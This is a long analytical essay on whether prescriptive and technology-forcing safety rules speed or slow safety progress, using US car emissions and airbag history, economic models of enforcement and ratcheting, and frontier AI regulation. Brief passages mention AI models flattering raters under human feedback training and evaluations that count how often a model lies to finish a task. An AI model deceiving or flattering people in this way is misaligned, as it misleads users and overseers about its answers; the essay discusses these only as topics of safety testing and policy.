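# Does Prescriptive Regulation Slow Safety Progress or Force It in Fast-Moving Technologies?

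## What prescriptive, performance and technology-forcing rules are

Safety regulation is the set of binding rules that governments use to make firms reduce the dangers of their products and operations. A prescriptive rule specifies the method, design or procedure a firm must use. A technology-forcing rule requires more than existing technology can deliver when the government makes the rule. Governments have written both kinds for cars, chemicals and other industries whose technology was changing quickly, and they have now begun to regulate artificial intelligence. The question is whether such rules make firms find and adopt better safety methods sooner or slow that process.

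One common view is that mandates spur invention. John Gardner, then US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, told Congress in 1967 that the technology for cleaner cars tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand" (quoted in Miller and Solomon, *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, 2009). Another is that mandates freeze technology, because once a law names a method, firms install it and have no reason to look for a better one. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield attribute the recent move away from detailed rules to a similar perception.

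Both answers can be right, because they mostly concern different rules. Gardner wanted limits that the industry would have to stretch to reach. The complaint that regulation freezes technology is about rules that name the method, and a government can set demanding limits without naming one, or the reverse. In their 2002 review of the economics, *Environmental Policy and Technological Change*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins called the evidence that environmental rules induce innovation a "partially full glass", which analysts see as mostly full or mostly empty. Analysts probably disagree partly because they have different rules, and different kinds of progress, in mind.

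### The forms a rule can take

Regulators use the usual terms for these rules inconsistently. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 National Academies report on high-hazard industries, reports that they use "performance-based" both for rules that require a result and for rules that require firms to adopt a management programme. The types of rule are easier to tell apart when applied to a single aim, such as cutting the carbon monoxide in car exhaust.

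A government could order every carmaker to fit a particular device, such as a catalytic converter, a chamber in the exhaust system where precious metals help turn pollutants into less harmful gases. This is a prescriptive requirement, also called a specification standard or technology standard. Compliance is easy to check because an inspector only has to look under the car. But a carmaker that invents a cleaner engine gains nothing under the rule, because it must fit the converter anyway.

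The government could instead set a limit in grams of carbon monoxide per mile and leave the method to the carmaker. This is a performance standard, and it is how the United States has regulated exhaust. The 1970 Clean Air Act allowed any technology, and most firms chose the catalytic converter because it was a good way to meet the limit. Figures in the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) show that about one new car in six had no catalyst in model year 1975. People sometimes misremember the standard as a device mandate. For example, Schmalensee and Stavins (2019), in *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act*, write that new American models from 1975 had to have catalytic converters.

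A performance standard needs a measurement that regulators trust, and the American system for car emissions involves extensive testing and approval. As the National Research Council described it in 2006, a carmaker had to show on prototypes that its cars would still meet the limit at 120,000 miles, for instance by ageing the catalyst artificially on a test bench, and could not sell them until the regulator approved the data. Regulators then tested cars already on the road and could order a recall at the maker's expense. The system therefore combined a performance standard with a licence, which is permission a firm must get before it sells.

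A management-based requirement makes a firm write, follow and show its own plan for handling a risk. The term comes from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation*, which studied food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Under such a rule for exhaust, a carmaker would have to identify the sources of its vehicles' pollution, choose controls, train its staff, audit the results and revise the plan. Governments tend to use this form where no single fix suits every firm and outcomes are hard to measure. Clark and Hadfield point out that the offence is failing to produce the plan or follow it. A carmaker that followed its plan would therefore comply even if its cars were dirty. The National Academies committee notes that these rules are prescriptive in the everyday sense, since they tell managers what to do, though they don't dictate the engineering. Firms can also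 comply without serious effort, and a regulator needs skilled staff to notice.

Disclosure rules only require a firm to publish information. Under a rule the Department of Transportation issued jointly with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), every new car in the United States since model year 2013 carries a window label that covers smog-forming emissions. The label rates the car against its competitors from 1 to 10, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *New fuel economy labels for cars and trucks are unveiled* (2011). A carmaker can sell a car that scores 1 without breaking the labelling rule, so any pressure to improve the score has to come from buyers.

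The alternative to all of these is liability, under which the government sets no requirement in advance and the firm pays if it causes harm. Roger Diamond, acting as his own lawyer, tried this for air pollution by suing 293 companies and municipalities, including carmakers, on behalf of the 7,119,184 residents of Los Angeles County. In *Diamond v. General Motors Corp* (1971), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case. Each resident would have had to prove a separate injury against each defendant, and Diamond was in effect asking the court to set stricter limits than legislators had. The judges described the open issue as "what kind, how much, how soon". They left individuals free to sue over their own injuries, so liability can work when one factory ruins one house, but it works badly when millions of cars cause harm together.

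### Specificity, stringency and enforcement

A rule's specificity and its stringency are separate properties, though people often say "prescriptive" when they mean "tough". Specificity is how closely the rule dictates the method. Stringency is how far compliance requires a firm to go beyond what it does or can do now, and technology-forcing rules are the most stringent. Enforcement is credible when firms believe the penalty will apply at the deadline even if the industry is not ready.

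A rule can dictate the method closely without requiring new technology. In 1977 Congress required new coal-fired power plants to remove some of the sulphur from their flue gas, which in practice meant installing scrubbers. Schmalensee and Stavins describe this as a political victory for the producers of high-sulphur Eastern coal, because plants could otherwise have cut their emissions by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. Scrubbers already existed, so nobody had to invent anything. By contrast, the 90% cuts in car exhaust emissions that Congress ordered in 1970 left the method open but went far beyond what technology on the market could achieve.

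Rules can be more or less specific. A court remarked in *Wood v. General Motors Corp.* (1988) that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, replies that the remark shows a lack of imagination, since someone may find a cheaper way to see. I think the reply is correct, and it matters more the faster the technology changes.

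How stringent a rule is depends on what firms could do, and firms have reasons to understate that. In the 1960s California followed the opposite of technology-forcing, a policy Miller and Solomon call technology-following. The state required exhaust controls only after regulators had certified two devices that worked at a reasonable cost, which gave carmakers a motive to keep quiet about their own progress. In March 1964 the major carmakers said they could not meet the state's new standard until 1967. In June regulators certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, which triggered the requirement for 1966. In August the carmakers announced that they had their own engine modifications, better than the devices and ready for the 1966 models.

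Writers also differ on how far beyond current practice a rule must go to count as technology-forcing. The National Research Council reserves the term for limits that firms could meet with technology already shown to work on an experimental or pilot scale. Miller and Solomon include limits that no existing technology can meet. Limits of the first kind are less risky, since a pilot plant is decent evidence that the target is possible.

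Enforcement can change while the text of a rule stays the same. US fuel economy standards require each carmaker's fleet to reach an average mileage but let the firm choose its engines, weights and models. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum civil penalty for missing the standards to $0 but otherwise left the statute and its regulations in place, as the law firm Sidley explained in *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*.

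The sulphur trading programme that Congress created in 1990 combined flexibility with firm enforcement. It capped power plants' total emissions at half the 1980 level and let each plant install controls, switch fuel, run less or buy allowances from other plants. Schmalensee and Stavins report that instruments measured emissions continuously, that the law set a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, and that compliance was nearly perfect. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, rightly lists credible enforcement and performance standards as separate conditions for regulation to spur innovation.

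### Which kind of progress, and compared with what

Economists usually divide technological change into stages. Jaffe and colleagues, following Joseph Schumpeter, separate invention (the first working version), innovation (bringing it to market) and diffusion (its gradual adoption). For safety, it is useful to distinguish between inventing new methods, spreading existing ones and measuring risk, because a single rule can help one of these and hurt another.

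New technology normally spreads slowly. Jaffe and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve, in which few firms adopt at first, then many, then the stragglers. Exhaust limits made adoption much faster. No new American car had a catalyst in model year 1974, but about four in five did in 1975. In California's 1964 episode, cleaner cars arrived a year earlier than the industry had said was possible, but the carmakers used none of the four independent devices. Many of the independent developers left the field, saying that the state's process was too unreliable to justify the investment. So the rule sped up adoption but probably reduced the number of people trying to invent.

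Measurement can improve without directly improving safety. Onboard diagnostics, the sensors and software that monitor a car's emissions controls, do not remove pollution themselves. Some manufacturers fitted them voluntarily from 1981, and California later expanded their scope and made them compulsory. They gave regulators a way to know when the controls had failed.

Judging whether a rule sped anything up also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The most ambitious attempt for air pollution is the EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990*, which compares actual history with a model of the United States without the 1970 law. In the model, 205,000 more people would have died prematurely. The agency's central estimate of the benefits is about $22 trillion, against costs of $523 billion. But the model assumes that pollution controls would have stayed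 as they were in 1970 in scope, form and stringency (EPA 2015). California was already tightening its own rules by then, so this assumption favours the act. The gap is so large that the benefits might well still exceed the costs under a less favourable baseline, though by a smaller amount.

The same problem arises with invention, where it is harder. If carmakers were telling the truth in March 1964, California's rule forced them to develop the modifications by August. If they already had the modifications, which seems likelier given the speed, the rule only got existing work into cars. Outside events can also make a rule look better or worse than it was. The sulphur programme cost much less than expected partly because Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, which made low-sulphur Western coal cheaper to ship east.

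### Terms from AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are usually called frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable AI models. These models are very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on huge amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The systems that meet this definition change every few months, so legislators who want a more stable one often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply.

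Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Clark and Hadfield describe misalignment as a gap between the goals an AI system is pursuing and the true goals of the people concerned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. But raters can prefer an answer that flatters them or sounds confident over a correct one. Companies do a fair amount of this work without any law requiring it, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. This makes it harder to estimate what regulation adds.

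An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. To test capability, evaluators might ask a model to break into a practice computer network. To test behaviour, they might stage a situation in which lying would help the model finish its task, and count how often it lies. Developers run many of these tests on their own models, and independent organisations run others. An AI performance standard would have to rely on evaluations as an exhaust standard relies on the grams-per-mile test. Regulators could not set a numerical limit without an evaluation they trust.

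A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which capabilities would make its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and what precautions it will take if it finds them, such as tighter security or a delayed release. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires a developer to write, publish and follow one combines a management-based requirement with disclosure. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with high-level principles under close oversight and move toward specific rules as safety practices mature, partly because they think regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed instructions.

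Their examples show that a more specific AI rule isn't necessarily a stricter one. A specific rule might require developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The leading developers were already doing that, so they would have had to change almost nothing. A principle might state only that AI systems should be safe and secure, but if a regulator enforced it literally, no developer could yet show that it complied.

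## Theory: when a mandate raises safety research and when it lowers it

A firm that cannot yet meet a rule can pay for research, ask for a delay, lobby against the rule or leave the market. Economists and legal scholars have tried to work out which of these a firm will choose, mostly by studying pollution and workplace hazards.

### Stringency and who responds to it

Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, offered a model to help officials design regulations that prompt new technology. In the model, a regulation is a stimulus whose effect depends on whether it covers a product or a production process, whether it sets a performance standard or a specification, how stringent it is, and how much time and certainty it gives firms. The industry that responds may not be the regulated one. For example, a limit on factory emissions can prompt a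 response from filter makers or from a chemical company with a substitute for the polluting ingredient. The response can be wider use of an existing method, an incremental improvement or a radical change.

The effect of a mandate depends on who responds, because industries differ in how readily they change. Ashford and colleagues draw on a theory of industrial ageing, in which a young industry changes its products quickly, then concentrates on cheaper production, and eventually does little of either. Monsanto was the only US manufacturer of PCBs, toxic fluids that insulated electrical equipment. When American officials began to act against PCBs, Monsanto closed its plant before the ban took effect, and other companies developed the substitutes. A regulator who had looked only at Monsanto might have concluded that the target could not be met.

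Ashford and colleagues call stringency the most important influence on innovation because it can change which technology is cheapest. Firms can often meet a mild standard more cheaply by adapting equipment they already own than by adopting a new technology. Under a strict standard, the new technology may be the cheapest option, since the old equipment can comply only at great expense. A mild rule therefore tends to produce small adjustments even when something much better is feasible.

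They support this with evidence from ten American rules issued after 1970. When the government proposed four of them, there was substantial doubt that anyone could comply. Radical innovations followed three of those four rules and none of the other six. Limits on lead and mercury in paint were also very strict, but paint makers already had substitutes and used more of them.

This is suggestive, but Ashford and colleagues picked the cases and describe their account of the facts as "somewhat subjective and impressionistic". Their definition of stringency is also a problem. They count a rule as stringent if it demands a large cut in exposure, if complying with existing technology is costly, or if compliance requires a significant technological change. A rule that meets the third criterion will bring technological change whenever firms obey it, so the claim is partly true by definition. It would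 be more informative to know why firms only sometimes obey such rules.

Too much or too little uncertainty about future rules can reduce safety research. Ashford and colleagues think that too much leads firms to do nothing, presumably because a firm can't choose a line of research without any idea what the government will want. When firms are too certain, they install the minimum that complies. A firm that knows the limit will be exactly 10 and stay there gains nothing by getting to 5, but some chance of a tighter limit later makes the extra margin valuable. Firms also respond to rules they expect. Most asbestos manufacturers had substantially complied with the federal workplace rule years before the government issued it.

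### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued in 1991 that strict rules often make firms more competitive. He and Claas van der Linde developed the idea in 1995, and people have often misquoted it since. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) follows a 1997 paper by Jaffe and Palmer in separating three versions. The weak version is that well-designed environmental regulation stimulates innovation. The narrow version is that flexible rules give firms a greater incentive to innovate than prescriptive ones do. The strong version is that the resulting innovation often more than covers the cost of complying.

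Most of the controversy is about the strong version. Critics argue that if a cleaner process would raise profits, a profit-maximising firm should already have adopted it. Defenders reply that firms miss such opportunities because managers put off projects with immediate costs and later benefits, and a mandate prevents the delay. Firms also underinvest in research that competitors can copy, so all of them may gain if a rule makes everyone invest at once.

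The weak and narrow versions matter more for safety, because a government may want safer products even if they cost firms money, though firms will fight a rule less hard if compliance pays for itself. The weak version is about how strict a rule is and the narrow version about how specific it is, and neither covers enforcement. Ambec and colleagues report a positive but uneven link between regulation and innovation in the statistical studies, but note a theoretical exception from a 2010 paper by Gans. A tighter cap on emissions reduces the use of fossil fuels, which leaves less to gain from burning them efficiently. A safety rule could have a similar effect if it shrank the market for a product so much that making the product safer was no longer worth the cost.

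### An illustration with one firm

A small model shows how stringency and enforcement interact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers do not come from any real industry.

A firm must meet a standard of difficulty s. If it spends r on safety research, its chance of meeting the standard is 1 − e^(−r/s). Extra spending has diminishing returns, and a standard twice as hard takes twice the spending to meet with the same probability. A firm that spends s has a 63% chance. If the firm fails, its expected loss is A, the penalty multiplied by the chance that the government enforces it.

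The firm's expected cost is therefore r + A × exp(−r/s). One more unit of research costs 1 and saves (A/s) × exp(−r/s) in expected penalties. The firm keeps spending until the saving falls to 1, which happens at r = s × ln(A/s), where ln is the natural logarithm. If s is at least A, even the first unit of research saves no more than it costs, so the firm spends nothing.

Suppose the penalty is 100. The table shows the firm's best choice when enforcement is certain (A = 100) and when it has a 50% chance of happening (A = 50).

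| Difficulty of the standard (s) | Research, certain enforcement | Chance of meeting the standard | Research, 50% enforcement | Chance of meeting the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 23 | 90% | 16 | 80% |
| 37 | 37 | 63% | 11 | 26% |
| 80 | 18 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

When enforcement is certain, research rises with the difficulty of the standard, s, until s is about 37, and then falls. Up to that peak, a harder standard takes more research to meet, and the firm finds the extra research worth buying. Past it, each unit of research adds so little to the chance of success that the firm spends less and accepts a greater risk of the penalty. At a difficulty of 80, it spends less than it would at a difficulty of 10, and it fails four times out of five. Low spending can therefore mean that a rule is too lax or too harsh. A firm that spends 20 might be facing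 a standard of about 8 or one of about 77.

Weak enforcement undermines ambitious rules the most. As long as the firm still does some research, halving the chance of enforcement reduces its research spending by about 0.69 × s, so the loss grows with the difficulty of the standard, s. The firm cuts its research by less than a third at s = 10 and by 70% at s = 37, and it stops research entirely at s = 80.

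The standard that produces the most research also differs slightly from the one that produces the most safety. Suppose that a standard's difficulty, s, measures how much safer the product would be if the firm met it. With certain enforcement, the firm's chance of success is 1 − s/100, so the expected safety gain is s × (1 − s/100), which is highest at s = 50. A regulator who wanted the largest expected gain would have to accept failure half the time, which politicians may find hard to defend.

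The model leaves out a lot. The firm gets no credit for coming close to the standard and would do no safety research without the rule, whereas real firms do some to please their customers. It has no rivals or suppliers, so the model can't capture the role that other companies played with PCBs. All the firm's research goes toward meeting the standard. The chance of enforcement stays the same whatever the firm does, which is probably the least realistic assumption.

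### Why a regulator may retreat at the deadline

If every carmaker misses a deadline for cleaner cars, the government can either enforce the rule, which may mean stopping the sale of new cars, or relax it. Before the deadline, the threat of enforcement gave firms a reason to do research. At the deadline it is too late for research, and enforcement mainly adds to the economic cost. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the government wants to promise enforcement in advance but later prefers not to carry it out. Firms can foresee this, so they have less reason to invest.

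Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed emissions control as a game between the regulator and the car industry. According to Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Yao's regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry could achieve. An industry whose members decide jointly on research will then invest too little, because the regulator can't tell whether poor progress is due to a hard task or little effort, and so has reason to ease the rule. Carmakers did win some delay of the exhaust limits that Congress set in 1970.

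But the government did not simply give in, and the carmakers eventually installed the controls. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, tried to explain how such a threat can work. Kleit's model makes the government's response uncertain, rather than the firm's abilities as in Yao's. The firm can move toward the standard cheaply by investing early or expensively by making changes at the last minute. A regulatory agency always wants to enforce, because the legislators who oversee its budget pushed for the standard. The president cares about the whole country and would lower the standard for a firm that had invested too little, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. The firm doesn't know which kind of president it faces. The game has two periods. If the president grants relief in the first, the firm learns that relief is available and makes no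 early investment in the second.

In equilibrium the firm either makes the full investment or misses the standard by a wide margin. A near miss is its worst choice, since the president would then enforce the standard anyway. The firm invests fully only if it thinks relief is fairly unlikely. In Kleit's numerical example, where early and late changes are equally expensive and the government is patient, the chance of a president strong enough to intervene must be below about 55%. If late changes cost six times as much as early ones, the threshold drops to about 43%. The higher cost makes enforcement worse for the firm, but it also makes the government more reluctant to enforce, and in this example the second effect is larger. For a government that cares very little about the future, perhaps because an election is close, the threshold is 20% or less. Kleit concludes that a government may need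 to be less "reasonable" if it wants firms to believe it will enforce the standard.

In the illustration above, suppose firms believe that the chance of enforcement falls steadily as the standard gets harder, from 100% for a trivial standard to zero for one of difficulty 100. Research then peaks at about 28, when the difficulty is about 22, and stops at a difficulty of 50. A standard of 37, which drew the most research under certain enforcement, now draws only about 20. If firms expect the government to back down from demanding rules, the government has to choose easier ones to get any research.

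Having many firms makes a mandate easier to enforce only if the firms differ. Kleit shows that an industry of identical firms is about as hard to regulate as a monopoly, since all of them fall short together. If one firm complies and the others don't, the government can punish the others while consumers buy from the one that complied.

Some forms of leniency avoid this problem. Ashford and colleagues favour a "fail-soft" approach to innovation waivers, which temporarily release a firm from a rule while it tries a new method. The agency is lenient with a firm that made an honest attempt and fell short, which reduces the risk of trying something new. Relief therefore goes to a firm that tried, rather than to the firm that invested least, as in Kleit's game. The agency can run such a policy only if it can observe effort, which takes staff who understand the technology well enough to recognise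 a half-hearted research programme.

### Hiding what is possible

Regulators can also tighten a rule after firms succeed, a practice economists call ratcheting. If a firm finds a cheap way to cut pollution by half, the regulator may soon require everyone to cut by half, and the firm loses much of what it gained from the discovery. A firm that expects this has a reason to do less research or keep quiet about the results. California's technology-following policy of the 1960s gave carmakers the same motive.

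Puller shows that competition can instead lead firms to do more research. In that model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the firms then compete for customers. A monopolist holds back on research, but a firm with rivals may want a tighter standard if it could meet it more cheaply than they could. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger energy rules, and an executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive weapon. When this motive is strong enough, a regulator who is free to revise the standard can get more innovation than one bound to a fixed standard.

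This complicates the advice to commit firmly in advance. Committing to enforce the rule helps in all of these models. Committing never to tighten it protects inventors from ratcheting, but it also removes the reward for a firm that hopes to impose a tougher rule on its rivals. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the leading firms act as competitors or as a bloc. Carnegie Mellon University has reported on a related model, in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as more firms in an industry become able to meet it. Tying the standard to what the industry could do motivated firms to develop new technology more effectively than ignoring it.

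The type of policy also matters when the government can't commit to a policy level in advance. *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment* (Datta and Somanathan, 2016) compares an emissions tax with a tradable emissions quota, assuming the government sets the level only after seeing the results of research. If the dirty technology has a constant cost per unit, the quota can lead firms to do research, but the tax has no effect on it.

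### Lock-in, measurement and waiting

A rule that names a method locks it in, partly because the maker of the approved device has a strong reason to oppose amending the rule. Rules that require the "best available" technology can also cause lock-in, because firms that have installed it have little reason to look for anything better. David Hart's 2018 review of research on environmental regulation found this in American water pollution rules for paper mills that used chlorine. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005), a survey of the theory, concluded that in competitive industries, market-based policies are usually better than command-and-control rules at encouraging firms to develop and spread better technology.

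Regulators still have a decent reason to require a specific method. In *When is Command-and-Control Efficient?*, Grossman and Cole (1999) point out that regulators can check for an approved device instead of measuring emissions. When results are expensive to measure, a performance standard may be impossible to enforce, and a prescriptive rule that will eventually become obsolete can be better than a flexible one that firms ignore.

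A weakness of performance standards is that firms work on what the regulator measures. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert (2020) studied European cars from 1998 to 2011, a period in which the European Union introduced an emission standard. Carmakers reduced their official emission ratings by 14%, partly by adopting better technology and partly by gaming the tests, and the standard missed its target. Volkswagen went further and fitted diesel cars with software that detected a test and cut emissions only during the test. Hart also treats this as innovation, aimed at getting around the rule.

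Firms can also neglect unmeasured work without cheating. Suppose a law required AI developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons. A developer with a fixed safety staff might move people onto those tests from research into whether models deceive their users. Measured safety would improve, but total safety might not. The loss of deception research would be smaller if the developer hired more people to run the tests, so its size depends partly on how scarce the relevant experts are.

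Firms may also wait for the rules to settle. Investments in equipment and research programmes are hard to reverse, so a firm that expects to know more next year has good reason to delay. Glazer and Lave (1994), in *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, use this to help explain why American fuel economy standards improved mileage more than higher petrol prices did. A carmaker may sensibly put off redesigning its engines because petrol prices can fall again, but a mandate with a deadline makes waiting less attractive.

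ITIF's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* distinguishes policy uncertainty, when firms expect a rule that doesn't exist yet, from compliance uncertainty, when a rule exists but a firm can't tell whether its product will satisfy it or how long approval will take. Policy uncertainty can prompt research even if the rule is never adopted, as the asbestos manufacturers' early compliance suggests. Compliance uncertainty looks more harmful, since a firm may build a safer product and still be unable to sell it.

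### When a weak AI rule lowers safety

AI products often pass through more than one company, so a rule on one company can change what another does. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled this with a regulator, a generalist firm that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for the model the generalist hands over, the specialist's finished product, or both. The two firms then bargain over how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist invests in safety, and the specialist adds more. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

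In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that matters. Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each firm's cost rises with the square of what it contributes. With the cost and revenue parameters all set to 1, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. When Laufer and colleagues impose a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist alone, safety falls to 0.49, even though the unregulated product already exceeded that minimum.

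If the firms always split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns 0.1875 without regulation. Under the rule, the generalist can contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 or abandon it. The specialist goes ahead because earning about 0.005 is still better than earning nothing. The generalist now earns 0.245. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far.

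Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one minimum backfires in every game of this simple type where both firms share the revenue. They also prove that a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, though a very high one would make the product unprofitable, so neither firm would build it. When they added performance as a second quality and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer, they found backfiring where the rule was slightly weaker than existing practice and fell mainly on the specialist.

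Rules on both firms can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles, and with an equal split each firm's earnings rise from 0.1875 to 0.25. A voluntary agreement would fail because, once the generalist had invested, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had promised. A rule makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

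The backfiring result depends heavily on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing extra for it, neither firm in the simple version would invest, so a mandate could not lower investment. This case better describes harms to outsiders, such as a cyberattack carried out with the product, than errors that annoy the customer. The effect is also modest in the simplest case, at 2% in the example with a minimum of 0.49 and at most a quarter with an equal split.

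Laufer and colleagues also assume that any firm can reach any level of safety by paying for it, so their result has little bearing on rules that demand a safety method nobody has found. They assume that the regulator measures safety perfectly and that nobody escapes the penalty. Their specialist can add to the model's safety but cannot reduce it, whereas a real one might weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it. The result is a reason to be wary of laws that regulate only the companies deploying AI and require slightly less safety than the developers already provide.

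## Car emissions and airbags: two mandates on the same industry

In 1970 the US government set carmakers two targets that they did not yet know how to meet. Congress ordered a 90% cut in exhaust pollution. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a new federal agency, ordered restraints that would protect people in a crash without being buckled, which in practice meant airbags. Each rule set a measurable result and left the design to the firms. Most new cars had catalytic converters by model year 1975, but no carmaker fitted airbags as standard across its American range until 1988. Because both rules applied to the same industry in the same decade, comparing them helps explain why some demanding rules succeed and others stall.

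### Cleaner exhaust, several years late

The 1970 Clean Air Act required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than 1970 cars. It also required new cars from 1976 on to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars. Because 1970 cars already had some emission controls, the required cuts in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons were about 95% compared with a car that had none.

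Carmakers warned of severe economic harm. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, said the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy" (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, had already argued in January 1969 that carmakers had done enough. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson 2016) reports that Heinen put the national cost of going further at $10 billion.

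California was already testing catalytic devices in 1964, but carmakers still lacked a system that worked for long enough. In May 1972 no manufacturer had yet run a car that stayed under the 1975 limits for the 50,000 miles the law required.

The only relief Congress allowed from the 1975 limits was a one-year postponement, which the head of the EPA could grant if the companies had tried in good faith and still lacked the technology, and if a delay was essential to the public interest. Volvo applied first, in March 1972, and Chrysler, Ford, General Motors (GM) and International Harvester followed. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, held three weeks of hearings and rejected all five applications.

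The four American firms sued, and in February 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. The judges thought a mistaken refusal would do more harm than a mistaken delay. If carmakers could not build enough legal cars, factories would close, whereas a delay would mean one more year of somewhat dirtier new cars. They therefore wanted strong evidence that the technology would be ready.

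Ruckelshaus held two more weeks of hearings and ruled in April. His ruling, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), shows roughly how close the technology was. Of the six cars in GM's latest test fleet that had finished their 50,000 miles, three met the limits and two nearly did. Ruckelshaus judged that models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass.

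The bigger worry was mass production. The industry needed some ten million catalysts a year and had no real experience making them. Ruckelshaus said warnings from carmakers alone would not have counted for much, because the carmakers wanted a delay. But two firms that supplied catalysts and their containers gave similar warnings, even though a delay would cost them sales.

So Ruckelshaus granted the extra year with conditions. In California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, the interim limits were tight enough to require catalysts on every passenger car. He thought most models sold elsewhere could meet their limits through engine changes. The limits, in grams per mile, were as follows.

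| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original target for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Limit in force by 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

When the relief came in April 1973, the carmakers had already made the long-term commitments, such as plant construction and tooling, needed to put catalysts on every 1975 car. This is probably one reason about four in five new cars had catalysts that year, even though most models outside California could supposedly have met the relaxed standards without them. If Ruckelshaus had granted the delay in 1972, the companies would have had much less reason to start building.

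The catalysts also depended on another industry, oil refining. Refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, but lead fouls a catalyst and stops it working. Schmalensee and Stavins note that in 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters.

Congress and the EPA then postponed the final limits again, to model year 1978. In August 1977, shortly before the 1978 models went on sale, Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. This is close to the retreat at the deadline that economists predict, though the government never gave up the limits altogether. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the original carbon monoxide limit six years late. The nitrogen oxide limit did not return to 0.4 until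 1994.

Nitrogen oxides were the hardest emissions to control. The catalysts of 1975 used oxygen to burn off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but breaking down nitrogen oxides means removing oxygen from them. One catalyst can do both only if the engine's air-fuel mixture stays within a narrow range. Three-way catalysts, which carmakers introduced widely around 1980, therefore need an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and electronics that keep correcting the mixture. Johnson traces much of the car's later computerisation to these controls, a result nobody anticipated when Congress passed the law.

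Estimates of the cost per car vary with what they count. In 1973 the National Academy of Sciences expected the controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 car, including $57 for the catalyst. In 1990 the EPA estimated the full cost of a 90% cut in emissions at about $746 per car compared with a pre-1970 car, which was substantial but far from ruinous. An analysis in Access Magazine attributed between a fifth and a third of the rise in car prices from 1967 to 2001 to federal rules on safety, emissions and fuel use combined.

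### Suppliers and the ban on sharing research

The carmakers entered the 1970s under a court order that stopped them from working together on emissions. During the 1960s they had handled pollution control jointly through their trade association, sharing patents and agreeing not to seek an advantage over one another. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued them under antitrust law, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution control equipment, according to the opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*.

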